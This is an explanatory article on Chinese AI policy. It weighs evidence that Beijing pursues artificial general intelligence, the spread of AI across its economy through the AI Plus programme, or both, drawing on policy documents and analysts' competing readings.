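# China's state-backed pursuit of artificial general intelligence and of AI use across its economy

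## How China makes AI policy, and what is in dispute

Since 2017 the Chinese government has treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a national priority. Most of what it has published about AI concerns its use in factories, hospitals, farms, schools and government offices. A much smaller part concerns research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Several Chinese companies, of which DeepSeek is the best known, also say they intend to build AGI. Specialists who read the same documents disagree about whether the state itself is pursuing AGI, the spread of useful AI, or both, and in what proportion. Some think the government wants practical AI, while some companies have larger ambitions. Others think there is a single strategy in which applying AI and developing AGI support each other.

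Definitions of AGI vary. The one above is close to the wording that *China is running multiple AI races*, a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, uses for what US technology companies hope to build. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng) can have that meaning, but it can also mean just "general-purpose AI", and part of the dispute is over which meaning officials intend. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. Diffusion is the spread of AI into everyday use by firms, public services and households. A frontier model is a general AI model at or near the best capability of its time, and an open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, was both. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI, or the processing capacity they supply.

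### Who makes policy

The Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body of about two dozen people, is at the top and signals priorities through its meetings. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns them into policy, which it issues to ministries and provinces. Beneath it, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy, the Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees manufacturing and telecommunications. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and polices its content. Provinces, cities and counties carry out most of the work.

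The lead agency for AI has changed more than once, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025). The science ministry coordinated the first national AI plan, in 2017. From 2020 the internet regulator dominated, at a time when the party was confident about Chinese AI and worried that recommendation algorithms and deepfakes would weaken its control over information. The NDRC, the economic planning agency, gained influence after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the Chinese economy slowed. It signed the generative AI rules of July 2023 second, behind the internet regulator and ahead of five other agencies. Signature order is one measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy, and Singer and Sheehan say it affects budgets and careers. The NDRC's high place is at least weak evidence that the leadership thinks of AI as an economic matter. In July 2025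 Singer and Sheehan still could not say which agency would lead the period that began with R1.

Five events mark the course of the policy:

- **July 2017:** The State Council publishes its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), with goals up to 2030.
- **April 2023:** The Politburo, meeting months after ChatGPT's release, stresses the development of 通用人工智能.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1 and brings a Chinese model to the global frontier.
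- **August 2025:** The State Council sets out AI Plus, the national programme to put AI into use across the economy and society.
- **March 2026:** The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, makes AI a central theme.

### How much a document weighs

The five-year plan has the widest reach of these texts. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Five-Year Plan Focuses on Industrial System and Opening Up* (2026), the party's Central Committee drew up recommendations for the latest plan in late 2025, the State Council consulted on a draft, and the state news agency Xinhua published the full text on 13 March 2026. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* describes itself as a statement of the state's "strategic intentions" and the government's priorities, so a goal that appears in it has the leadership's agreement.

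The plan's numerical targets vary in how firmly they commit officials. The newsletter China Policy explains that officials answer strictly for binding targets, while indicative targets depend on market activity. Much of the text contains no numbers. In *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' views from Stanford's DigiChina project, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute calls recent five-year plans "high-level guidance". Ben Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the new one "long on aspirations and short on specifics".

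The government work report, which the premier presents to the legislature each March, covers a single year and so shows what the government considers pressing. AGI gets a modest mention in the five-year plan of March 2026 but none in that month's work report. From this, the writer Johanna Costigan infers in the DigiChina collection that officials regard AGI as a longer-term goal.

AI Plus is based on a third type of document, the "opinion". The *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*, in force since July 2012 and available from the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), define 15 types. A "decision" makes arrangements on an important matter. A "notice" can assign lower bodies tasks they must carry out. An "opinion" presents views on an important question and ways of handling it. Opinions are not strictly binding and leave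 local officials room to choose how to act, but they draw authority from whoever issues them.

*Q&A* (Patel, 2026), an explainer on climate policy from the website Carbon Brief, illustrates the difference between opinions and binding measures. In April 2026 the general offices of the party's Central Committee and of the State Council jointly issued opinions on fossil fuels, showing every official that the most senior leaders approved. A day later the Central Committee and the State Council issued binding measures, under which central officials led by the NDRC grade each province. A province that misses any one of five control indicators is rated "unsatisfactory" and must take corrective measures. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) is an opinion, issued with the cabinet's authority to every province and ministry.

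A ministry's plan has less reach because, under the 2012 regulations, a ministry generally may not give orders to a provincial or city government. It may write to the matching department there, but when a subject involves several ministries, they must agree before any of them may send anything to lower levels of government. The plans that followed AI Plus are therefore organized by sector. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, includes a goal of selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises, and CSET (2025) describes a companion plan for power companies, coal mines and offshore drilling.

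City measures rank lowest among government documents and apply only in the city that issues them. But they are often the most informative, because city governments name the bureau responsible for each task.

Articles in state media are not binding, but they can help with interpreting policy. *An anon asks the question*, a debate between an imaginary Believer and an imaginary Skeptic that the newsletter ChinaTalk published in early 2025, uses two of them as evidence. The Skeptic cites an opinion piece in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, as an official clarification. The piece appeared a couple of months after the Politburo meeting of April 2023 and explained the meeting's term as AI that can do many tasks. The Believer replies with a February 2025 article in the same paper, in which Gao Wen, the head of a state laboratory who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote of a transition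 from "weak" to "strong" AI. Both articles are weaker evidence than a policy text, because a scientist may be expressing only his own view and a commentator may explain a phrase more narrowly than the Politburo meant it.

### From a slogan to a local target

AI Plus began as a slogan. It appeared in the 2024 work report, and in July 2025, a month before the State Council's opinions, Singer and Sheehan called it a "policy meme", a rallying cry that helped officials and companies raise resources but did not assign tasks to ministries. Local governments acted without waiting for those assignments. Liaoning province said it would build an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. In April 2025, Guangdong's provincial office for AI and robotics published *"AI Plus" Application Scenarios, First Batch* (“人工智能+”应用场景（第一批）), a list of 30 categories of use in manufacturing, education, medicine and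 safety.

Chongqing, a large municipality in the south-west, shows how a local government responds to a central document. Less than four months after the State Council issued its opinions, the city government's general office issued its own *"AI Plus" Action Plan* (重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案, 2025). The State Council wanted uptake of certain AI devices and agents to pass 70% by 2027; Chongqing promised to pass 70% by 2026 and 80% by 2027. The city assigned each task to named bureaus and put the coordinating office in its development and reform commission, with the executive vice-mayor as convenor. Later the same month, the city's economy and information commission set further targets of 30 "industry brains" and 40 "future factories" by 2027 in an *"AI + Manufacturing" Implementation Plan* (重庆市促进实数融合推动“人工智能+制造”实施方案, 2025). Shenzhen issued a similar plan for 100 scenarios and models, according to ETO's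 *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news.

Incentives pass down through the government along with targets. When Chongqing reviews the managers of its state-owned firms, it now treats the research portion of their AI spending as profit, so that this spending does not count against them. The State Council had encouraged universities to recognise contributions to open-source AI when they assess staff, and Chongqing assigned two city bodies to explore counting such work towards academic titles and performance reviews. The city also offers compute vouchers that subsidise the rental of computing capacity.

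The incentives for local officials are less formal. They pursue AI projects to attract investment and to show their superiors that they are competent. Singer and Sheehan describe how local governments and state-owned firms with billions of dollars in debt hurried to adopt DeepSeek's models in 2025, much as they had hurried to buy AI after the 2017 plan. The results can be poor. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina collection that local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional and national targets, often without considering the power grid or demand. The new five-year plan gives central planners more say over where they are built.

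Local targets are also less firm than they look. Chongqing's *AI Development Plan for 2026–2030* (重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划, 2026) marks 11 of its 13 indicators as "expected" and only two as binding. The binding ones require that unlawful information make up at most 5% of training data and that at least 90% of what models generate pass inspection. The plan gives no 2025 figure for its headline goal of 90% uptake by 2030, so nobody can measure progress from a baseline. The city adds in a note that the indicators serve only as guidance and reference. Either side in the dispute could cite the plan, because it assigns Chongqing's own AGI institute to research systems that generalise across domains and learn by themselves, and also asks for uses of that work in emergency services, medicine, schools and transport.

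Announcements are therefore weak evidence of spending. In its AI Plus opinions, the State Council calls for more fiscal support but gives no figure in that clause. Chongqing tells its finance bureau to coordinate funds and hopes for money from the central government, also without giving a figure in the abridged text it published.

The large figures that do appear may describe something other than a budget. In January 2025, the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in support for AI. ChinaTalk's Skeptic notes that this is spread over five years and covers robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing as well as AI models. The package also mixes equity with loans, bonds, insurance and leasing, and companies must repay the loans. The Skeptic says an earlier "AI megaproject" came to about $300 million across dozens of small research projects.

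### Intentions, money and companies

Much of the argument about China and AGI conflates what the state intends, what it funds and what companies do. Policy documents are evidence of intention, while budgets, fund records and purchases are evidence of funding. The evidence for what companies do is the models they train, the chips they buy and what their founders say their goals are. Writers on both sides often infer one of these from another without justifying the step. R1, for instance, shows what a Chinese company could do, but it does not show that Beijing had an AGI programme, since the hedge fund High-Flyer owned and financed the company that made it, without outside investors. Nor does a State Council document that discusses farm machinery and hospital software at length prove that nobody in China is trying to build AGI.

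Under the "market-dominant" principle of the State Council's 2017 plan, firms choose technical approaches while the government plans, supports and regulates. Murphy reads the 15th Five-Year Plan as going further, giving leading firms more freedom over approaches, partners and spending, even in state-funded projects. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) attributes most of the growth of Chinese AI to innovation at private firms. RAND judges that state support has helped these firms, though some of it is wasteful.

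The state can change what a company does without giving an order. In the DigiChina collection, Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management lists some of the incentives it uses. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when public bodies compare bids, and energy subsidies have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. The developer Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the five-year plan was final, because public contracts had in practice come to require it. Sun thinks the state shapes the conditions and firms follow their interests, though an outsider could take this for central direction.

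The state also exerts direct control in some cases. Singer and Sheehan report that after DeepSeek released R1, provincial authorities in Zhejiang began to screen the company's prospective investors, and some of its staff reportedly gave up their passports. The government was guarding a valuable company, which it would have reason to do whether or not it shared the company's goal. According to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the heads of Chinese AI laboratories reported no official pressure in the summer of 2026 to stop releasing open-weight models, although press reports indicated that Beijing was considering limits on the export of advanced models.

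## The case that Beijing puts application before AGI

Specialists who think Beijing mainly wants practical AI agree that China's leaders take AI seriously. But they doubt that those leaders share a belief common in Silicon Valley, and influential in Washington under President Biden, that AGI will arrive within years and give whoever builds it first a lasting advantage.

### The op-eds by Schmidt and Shanahan

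On 19 August 2025 the New York Times published "Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.", an op-ed by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu, a researcher on Chinese technology. In the extracts in New Savanna's *NYTimes on AI* (2025), they warn that the United States could fall behind China, which they describe as "far less concerned with creating A.I. powerful enough to surpass humans". Their evidence is mostly about products. Chinese companies had put AI into the superapp WeChat, hospitals, electric cars and home appliances, and farmers were competing to improve AI tools for the harvest. Schmidt and Xu think existing models, used carefully, can already bring many of the benefits people expect from AGI in science, education and health care.

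Schmidt said he once thought the United States and China were competing as peers in AI, but came to see that the Chinese were concentrating on "applying it to everything", R&D World reported.

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, drew a similar contrast in an op-ed. He had also challenged the idea of an "AI arms race" in July 2025 on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where he is an adjunct senior fellow. In a reply to both op-eds, CSET says their main point is that American companies are so fixed on reaching AGI through large language models that they neglect practical uses and other lines of research. CSET's researchers agree with this criticism but reject the suggestion that China has lost interest in AGI. Evidence that America neglects application does little to establish what Beijing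 wants.

Schmidt and Xu also cite a survey of 475 members of an AI society, more than three quarters of whom thought current approaches unlikely to lead to a breakthrough. AI has improved so much since then that the survey now carries less weight. A newer version of the case relies on prices. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the Chinese models launched around one recent Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. When good models are cheap and plentiful, a country gains more from using them well than from owning the best one. This is true only while the gap in quality stays small. If AI begins to do the research that produces better AI, the leader could pull away, and cheap models a few months behind might no longer be good enough.

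Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute had made the case a few months earlier from the Chinese leadership's own statements, in *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025). He starts from a question that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University put to a panel in Washington. Krejsa asked why the American lead in AI had not done more to destabilise relations, since Xi Jinping ought to find it almost intolerable if he believed what American laboratories say about AI transforming the economy. Rinehart answers that the Chinese leadership is not competing for AGI breakthroughs. State television summed up Xi's message at the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI as self-reliance and an "application-oriented approach".

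### Chan's three explanations

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy at Brookings, makes this case most fully in *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026), an essay published on 15 February in the newsletter High Capacity. He starts by asking why only American policymakers seem preoccupied with a race to AGI. Policymakers in both countries see similar stakes in quantum technology, fusion and space, and AI may matter more than any of these. China's own AI founders also talk about AGI all the time.

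One explanation is doubt about the technical path to AGI. Many American technology leaders take scaling laws to mean that adding compute to today's kind of model will eventually produce AGI. Chinese technology leaders do not give the very short timelines for AGI that some of the Americans do. Official Chinese documents give dates for AI adoption but none for a sudden leap in what AI can do. In 2025 a senior DeepSeek researcher warned that AI could take over human work within 10 to 20 years, a warning Chan calls rare.

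Chan also finds little belief in China that the first country to reach AGI wins everything. At a conference on AGI at Tsinghua University in early 2026, Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, said that once someone has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better. He gave electric cars as an example, and another speaker, Yang Qiang, cited the internet, which began in America but which Chinese companies used to build products such as WeChat.

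The last explanation is that officials see AI as a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, computers and the internet, can improve almost every industry. AI Plus resembles Internet Plus, a 2015 programme that promoted the internet across the economy. "Nobody 'won' the internet," Chan writes; countries competed over how much use they could make of it.

This last explanation has the best support, because it rests on the government's own programmes. Chan relies on two conference speakers, who were not there as officials, for the claim that winner-take-all thinking is absent. A country that expects to catch up quickly may also still want AGI and worry less about being first. Doubt about the technical path doesn't rule out ambition either, since a government unsure which method will work has a reason to pay for several, and CSET's researchers think China is doing this.

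### What a race would look like

Chan takes seriously the objection that Beijing might be racing in secret, and names three things an outsider could watch for:

- Beijing would let companies import as many of Nvidia's H200 AI chips as they could get. In February 2026 it was allowing some imports while trying to protect China's own chip industry.
- It would take control of data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and centralise their compute. The "nationwide integrated compute network" that it is planning is a long-term effort to make better use of scattered facilities.
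- It would turn from open to closed models, to keep rivals from benefiting. Beijing was instead promoting open models at home and abroad.

Chan saw none of these in February 2026, but the Asia Society noted that by that summer Beijing was reportedly considering export limits on advanced models.

These are good tests for a crash programme but poor ones for anything slower. A government that expected AGI in 15 years would have good reason to protect its chipmakers now, since it could not count on American chips for that long. Centralised compute is a doubtful test even of a fast race, because private companies run the American race to AGI in their own data centres, and a Chinese race on the same pattern would not involve centralised compute.

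Chan's other reply to the objection is that Beijing does not hide its interest in AGI. Officials use the term 通用人工智能 in public, and state-run laboratories with AGI in their names work openly in Beijing, Chongqing and Hefei. But earlier in the essay Chan argues that the term in official texts means something closer to "general-purpose AI". If so, officials who use it are not being open about AGI. The laboratories are stronger evidence of openness, and they also show that public money is already going into research with AGI as its stated aim.

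### The ChinaTalk debate

On 2 April 2025, ten months before Chan's essay, ChinaTalk published its debate between a Believer and a Skeptic and judged the Skeptic the winner, especially on government policy. ChinaTalk found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no central push to build it.

Some of the Skeptic's best points concern what the bureaucracy did after the Politburo mentioned 通用人工智能 in 2023. The industry ministry opened a funding round that included the term, but the projects were to set up data centres with only 1,024 graphics processors (the chips that train AI) by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The ministry also grouped the subject with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot Ernie in March 2023, but had to wait months for rules and a licence before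 releasing it to the public. That delay shows caution about public use, which need not slow laboratory research.

The disagreement over chips is the hardest to settle. The Believer says China has no giant clusters because US export controls deny it the chips, and that it would build them if it could. The Skeptic answers that China added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but that they sit in small and often underused data centres because no investor believes in AGI enough to bring them together. Both explanations fit the absence of large clusters. The Skeptic's is stronger if the scattered chips could work together, but a count of chips does not show that they could, since they may differ in make and quality and belong to many owners.

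ChinaTalk's verdict concerned what China intended, not what it could achieve, and considered only the evidence as of early 2025. The debate counted people as believers in AGI only if they expected AI to surpass humans in essentially all relevant fields within years rather than decades. The Skeptic would therefore win even if China's leaders wanted AGI but expected it around 2045.

The evidence about investors has become outdated fastest. In early 2025 the Skeptic could say that no major Chinese start-up, excluding DeepSeek, was worth more than $3.3 billion. In early 2026 Dowson Tong, a senior Tencent executive, said at Davos that two AI model companies had just made some of the biggest stock market debuts in Hong Kong, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*.

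### The race as an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at the University of Cambridge, concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes this passage. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, one of his co-authors describes how the story took hold in Washington. After ChatGPT, policy circles came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever had it first would dominate. These beliefs made it urgent to slow China down, and the Biden administration chose chips as the way to do it.

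American AI companies have an interest in the claim that China is racing to AGI. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke point out that companies invoke the Chinese threat when they ask for energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and relief from state regulation. This interest is a reason to check the companies' claims carefully, but it does not make them false.

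The two authors give more important, direct evidence about China in The Wire China. They write that most of the influential policy advisers there see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it, and that China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority or target. Their most persuasive point is about timing. During 2024 the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek released models that matched Western frontier performance. By their account, Beijing responded by pushing adoption harder through AI Plus, whereas a government eager for AGI might have put much more money into frontier models. They saw no sign of a large investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project.

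All of this evidence is public, and a secret military programme would leave little trace in it. The claim that Beijing puts application before AGI is therefore hardest to check in the defence sector. Chinese military writers do discuss AGI. In January 2025 the armed forces' newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), though a newspaper article is not proof of a weapons programme.

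### Incentives from the state, goals from the companies

In a more moderate version of the case, the state strongly influences how companies work but has little influence over what they aim for. Charles Sun's account of incentives in the DigiChina collection fits this view, as does RAND's judgement that private companies have driven most of the growth in Chinese AI. In a podcast for AI Proem, Chan likewise describes a mix of industrial policy and private experimentation, using tools such as compute vouchers and local government support.

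This would explain why DeepSeek's founder can call AGI his company's destination while the premier talks about AI-enabled phones. It also makes the state's position harder to describe, because compute vouchers help an AGI laboratory as much as a maker of hospital software, and the government may be paying for AGI research that it never chose. But private companies don't set all the goals. State-backed laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Lab have a key role in foundational research, according to a summary of the RAND report in Chan's newsletter, High Capacity.

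Chan co-wrote the RAND report and wrote the Brookings commentary on China's "multiple AI races", so the agreement between the two texts is not independent confirmation.

### How far the argument reaches

Beijing's heavy support for application is some evidence that it does not expect AGI soon. Chips are scarce in China, and those used to answer patients' questions in a hospital are unavailable for training a frontier model. A leadership that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within three years would be unlikely to spend its efforts on AI in home appliances. But this support is little evidence of how Beijing views AGI in the longer run, because application brings companies revenue and data that they can use for research. Some Chinese scientists also expect AGI to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world, so they see a factory robot as both an application and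 a way to research AGI.

Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI development strategies at Nankai University, said at Davos that the AI Plus document does not mention AGI, but that this does not mean the government fails to see its importance. According to Geopolitechs' transcript of the discussion, he said the government had put more emphasis on diffusion. Gong is defending the policy, so his reading is not neutral, but a document about adoption would not be expected to set out a research programme.

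Readers can just as easily read too much into the absence of a crash programme. The Manhattan Project is an extreme case, and governments pursue most long-term research through institutes, grants and sustained funding. Chan concludes only that he finds no support for an "all-out, state-driven rush", which is compatible with a modest programme that runs for decades. The laboratories he lists could be part of one.

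In August 2026, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* described AGI as moving up Beijing's list of AI priorities, though not yet the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. If that is right, the sceptics' evidence from 2025 is a weaker guide to what Beijing wants now.

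## The case that Beijing pursues AGI and application together

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang wrote the reply to the op-eds that CSET published in August 2025. Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, was formerly the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China, and Chang is CSET's senior specialist on Chinese science and technology. They accept that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society, but say it has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI" and is doing both at once.

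Hannas and Chang also say that China is backing several technical routes to AGI: large language models like DeepSeek's; brain-inspired AI, which copies features of biological brains; hybrid systems that use brain-computer interfaces; and embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world, for example in a robot, and learns from the results. They held this view well before DeepSeek became famous. In July 2023 their team concluded from Chinese research papers that the country was moving towards broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy", according to CSET's *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"*.

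Their definition of AGI varies between texts. The reply defines it as AI that exceeds human cognitive skills in all domains, which is close to superintelligence. A study of Wuhan from three months earlier defined it as AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive operations. Most of their evidence concerns AGI in this less demanding sense.

### Why using AI might lead to AGI

The argument starts from leading Chinese scientists' doubts about large language models, which Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*. Zhu Songchun, who directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), compares China's progress with large models to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, expects more gains from scale but thinks human-level AI will have to be embodied. These scientists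 doubt that a model can understand the world by learning only from what people have written about it.

A machine that acts can learn from the results of its actions. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China's Embodied AI*, give the example of robots on a car assembly line. Most factory robots today stay in one place and do one job. Robots with embodied AI would move about, build a sports car and then a light truck, adapt to changes on the line, and share what they learned with each other. Every robot in use would add data, and physical constraints would make the AI less likely to hallucinate. The AI might also learn social skills by working beside people.

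If Beijing is pursuing AGI and application together, using AI is partly a way of researching it. In Wuhan, state-backed institutes are putting AI into the city's firms and building a simulator of its social life. Their developers expect AI to learn from the city and then run it better. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes this as a cycle in which "implementation is part of the growth trajectory".

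Company founders describe a similar loop. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, talks of building a brain, giving it hands and feet, and feeding the results of its actions back into the model. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes him and Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who argues that static data can contain only what people have already expressed. American laboratories hope for a faster loop in which AI writes the code for better AI. The Chinese loop has to wait for events in the physical world, so a government that believed in it would have little reason to expect AGI within two or three years.

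Hannas and colleagues suggest that profits from applied AI could also fund AGI research. Chinese planners already have a similar scheme for brain science, called "one body, two wings" (一体两翼), under which revenue from medical treatments funds work on advanced AI and cognitive enhancement. The funding argument is the safest part of their case because it doesn't depend on robots yielding insights into general intelligence.

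Hannas and colleagues also see a political motive. Large language models are hard to censor because their inner workings are opaque. Zhu proposes AI that is guided by built-in values as it learns, and they think this appeals to a Communist Party that wants advanced AI to stay within its ideology.

### How strong the scientific evidence is

The quotations show that senior people hold these views, but not how widely Chinese researchers share them. *Chinese Critiques* draws on 63 papers selected from a search for work since 2021 on AGI and language models, and highlights 24 that deal with the models' shortcomings. Some of the 24 are about better prompting or cheaper fine-tuning, which researchers would work on if they wanted language models to succeed. Language models have also become much better at reasoning since the study came out in January 2025, so the suggestion that they are a dead end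 is now less convincing.

The number of papers on embodied AI is also modest. Tsinghua University, the most prolific institution, produced 43 between January 2022 and September 2025. The team counted only papers with the term in the title or abstract, and the total has been rising since 2023, but 43 papers in almost four years is not many for a national route to AGI.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from a capable robot to a general intelligence. Fitting ten thousand car doors can teach a robot a lot about that task, but the experience helps with AGI only if it makes the AI better at tasks unlike the ones it practised. Hannas and colleagues describe no experiment in which that happened. They acknowledge that it is hard to establish how well Chinese researchers transfer skills from simulation to real settings, and how much of the work will speed up AGI rather than just produce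 better robots. ChinaTalk has its Skeptic object more bluntly to new approaches in general, pointing out that AI's history is full of failed research programmes that would have produced AGI had they worked.

Much of the robot data also comes from outside the ordinary economy. The Shanghai company AgiBot runs a data-collection factory with more than 100 human-operated robots. Local governments have paid for "boot camps" where hundreds of robots practise real-world tasks, partly under human remote control. China could build these training facilities without deploying AI in workplaces such as hospitals. If they prove to be the main source of useful data, AI Plus contributes little to AGI research except money and customers.

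Hannas and colleagues could answer that Chinese researchers also apply "embodiment" to virtual environments, so a software agent in an office can learn from its surroundings too. That makes the argument more plausible but harder to disprove. They count self-driving cars, household appliances and the Wuhan social simulator as embodied AI, and under such a broad definition almost any use of AI could pass for AGI research.

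The scientists disagree about how much embodiment matters. The neuroscientist Pu Muming wants a language model to serve as the robot's brain. According to Qian, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, thinks embodiment is crucial but expects large models to remain the foundation. Qian sees no clear interest in robots at DeepSeek. Much of the Chinese enthusiasm for embodied AI is therefore about adding to language models, which American laboratories are also doing.

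### What officials may be paying for

Officials could support embodied AI without caring whether it leads to AGI. *Embodied AI*, a study by MERICS, a German think tank that specialises in China, treats the subject mainly as robotics policy and links it to Xi's habit of looking to technology to solve economic and social problems. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says embodied AI might ease the problems of a sluggish economy and an ageing population. It says only that leadership in the field could "in theory" put China ahead in the race to AGI.

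Qian takes a position between the two camps, calling Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". In Qian's account, the state probably supports robots because the workforce is shrinking, while scientists who want self-improving machines describe their work in the state's terms. Some state-backed laboratories have interpreted AI Plus creatively to justify research aimed at AGI. A chip shortage gives companies another reason to favour a theory of AGI in which factories matter more than compute.

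These ideas have nevertheless reached China's top leaders. Zheng Nanning, a professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, defines AGI as machines that can cope with physical surroundings and social life as well as data. If Qian is right, Hannas and Chang accurately describe what many Chinese scientists are trying to do, but overstate how much the state shares that goal.

### Johnson's two pillars

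Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, goes further in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025). He argues that frontier breakthroughs and diffusion are inseparable parts of the party's strategy, which he calls a "single, state-directed project". Breakthroughs would give China sovereign control of general intelligence, while diffusion would bring growth and political legitimacy. Both belong to a "new national system" (新型举国体制), in which the party mobilises state institutions, elite laboratories and firms. The state builds compute centres, funds research and sets standards, and it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to put breakthroughs to use at scale.

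Hannas and Chang connect application to AGI mainly through a theory of learning, in which machines become more general through use. Johnson connects them through politics and economics, so his argument would hold even if embodied AI failed. But it requires that China's leadership has chosen AGI as a goal and steers companies towards it. Hannas and Chang also describe China's approach as state-driven, but their main point would hold even if the state only funded several lines of research and let companies choose their own aims.

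Most of the central texts Johnson relies on do not mention AGI. He says Xi's 2018 speech on AI presupposed AGI ambitions, though Xi did not use the term. He calls Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 a "tacit endorsement" of AGI. He says that in AI Plus the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark of modernisation and promoted "AGI-adjacent" capabilities, but Gong Ke said at Davos that the document does not mention AGI. Without Johnson's interpretations, the texts show only that the leadership wants powerful AI of its own and wants everybody to use it, which the sceptics also believe.

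Johnson also treats general models as if they were AGI. At a June 2025 industry ministry meeting, officials discussed "general large models" (通用大模型), and he concludes that they had written AGI into industrial strategy. But ordinary chatbots run on general large models, and Qian points out that the 15th Five-Year Plan distinguishes AGI from general-purpose large models. The plan also names AGI as something to explore, however, so Johnson may have been right about where policy was going before the central texts showed it.

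Johnson could fairly reply that his case rests on a pattern across many texts, which is better evidence than a single text if some of them clearly refer to AGI. Two local examples do. Beijing's city government backed BIGAI from its founding in 2020, and Shanghai published a programme in April 2025 that listed branches of AGI research. Other examples are doubtful. Johnson cites contests in Inner Mongolia and Anhui for "innovation applications" of 通用人工智能, which drew more than 120 firms and 300 project teams respectively, but "general-purpose AI" would be at least as good a translation in their names. ChinaTalk's Skeptic says that the fine print of local AGI initiatives is mostly about uses such as health care and urban management. Johnson also omits the Politburo's own use of 通用人工智能 in April 2023, which would have supported his case better than the speeches he quotes.

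His evidence from companies includes Wu Yongming's statement that AGI is a certainty. He takes this as a sign of what the party-state believes, but Wu speaks for Alibaba.

Hannas and Chang have an answer to the objection about translation. They told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that the researcher Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 for the same concept as AGI, and that the thousands of Chinese documents their team has studied use the two terms interchangeably. In a note to *Chinese Critiques*, however, they and their co-authors agreed with another group that the right translation depends on context and is sometimes "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The note's position is easier to defend, because a ministry may mean something else by the term even when a scientist uses it for human-level AI.

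### What the United States should do

In their reply to the op-eds, Hannas and Chang argue that the United States should pursue several approaches to AI and back them with national resources. *Chinese Critiques* recommends public support for alternatives to the American "monoculture" of language models. After studying Wuhan, the team advised Washington to watch whether the project spreads to other cities and to consider putting AI into American industry sooner. By December 2025 they wanted the United States and its allies to monitor Chinese AI together and to test China's claims against benchmarks. CSET quotes Hannas as telling Newsweek that spending billions more on data centres "isn't enough".

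The United States could stay ahead in chips and language models and still lose to China if Hannas and Chang are right, because nobody would be measuring the work that mattered. But if the sceptics are right, an American programme to match China's pursuit of AGI would be responding to a race that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, in The Wire China, call a misleading narrative.

Much of the advice would be sound either way. Whether to fund alternatives to language models depends on how capable language models can become, whatever Beijing thinks. Schmidt and Xu also want more practical use of AI. Better monitoring is most valuable while the dispute remains open. Johnson's reading would change more, because if all Chinese AI belongs to one state project, Washington has reason to worry about a maker of hospital software as well as a frontier laboratory.

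### Where the two cases part

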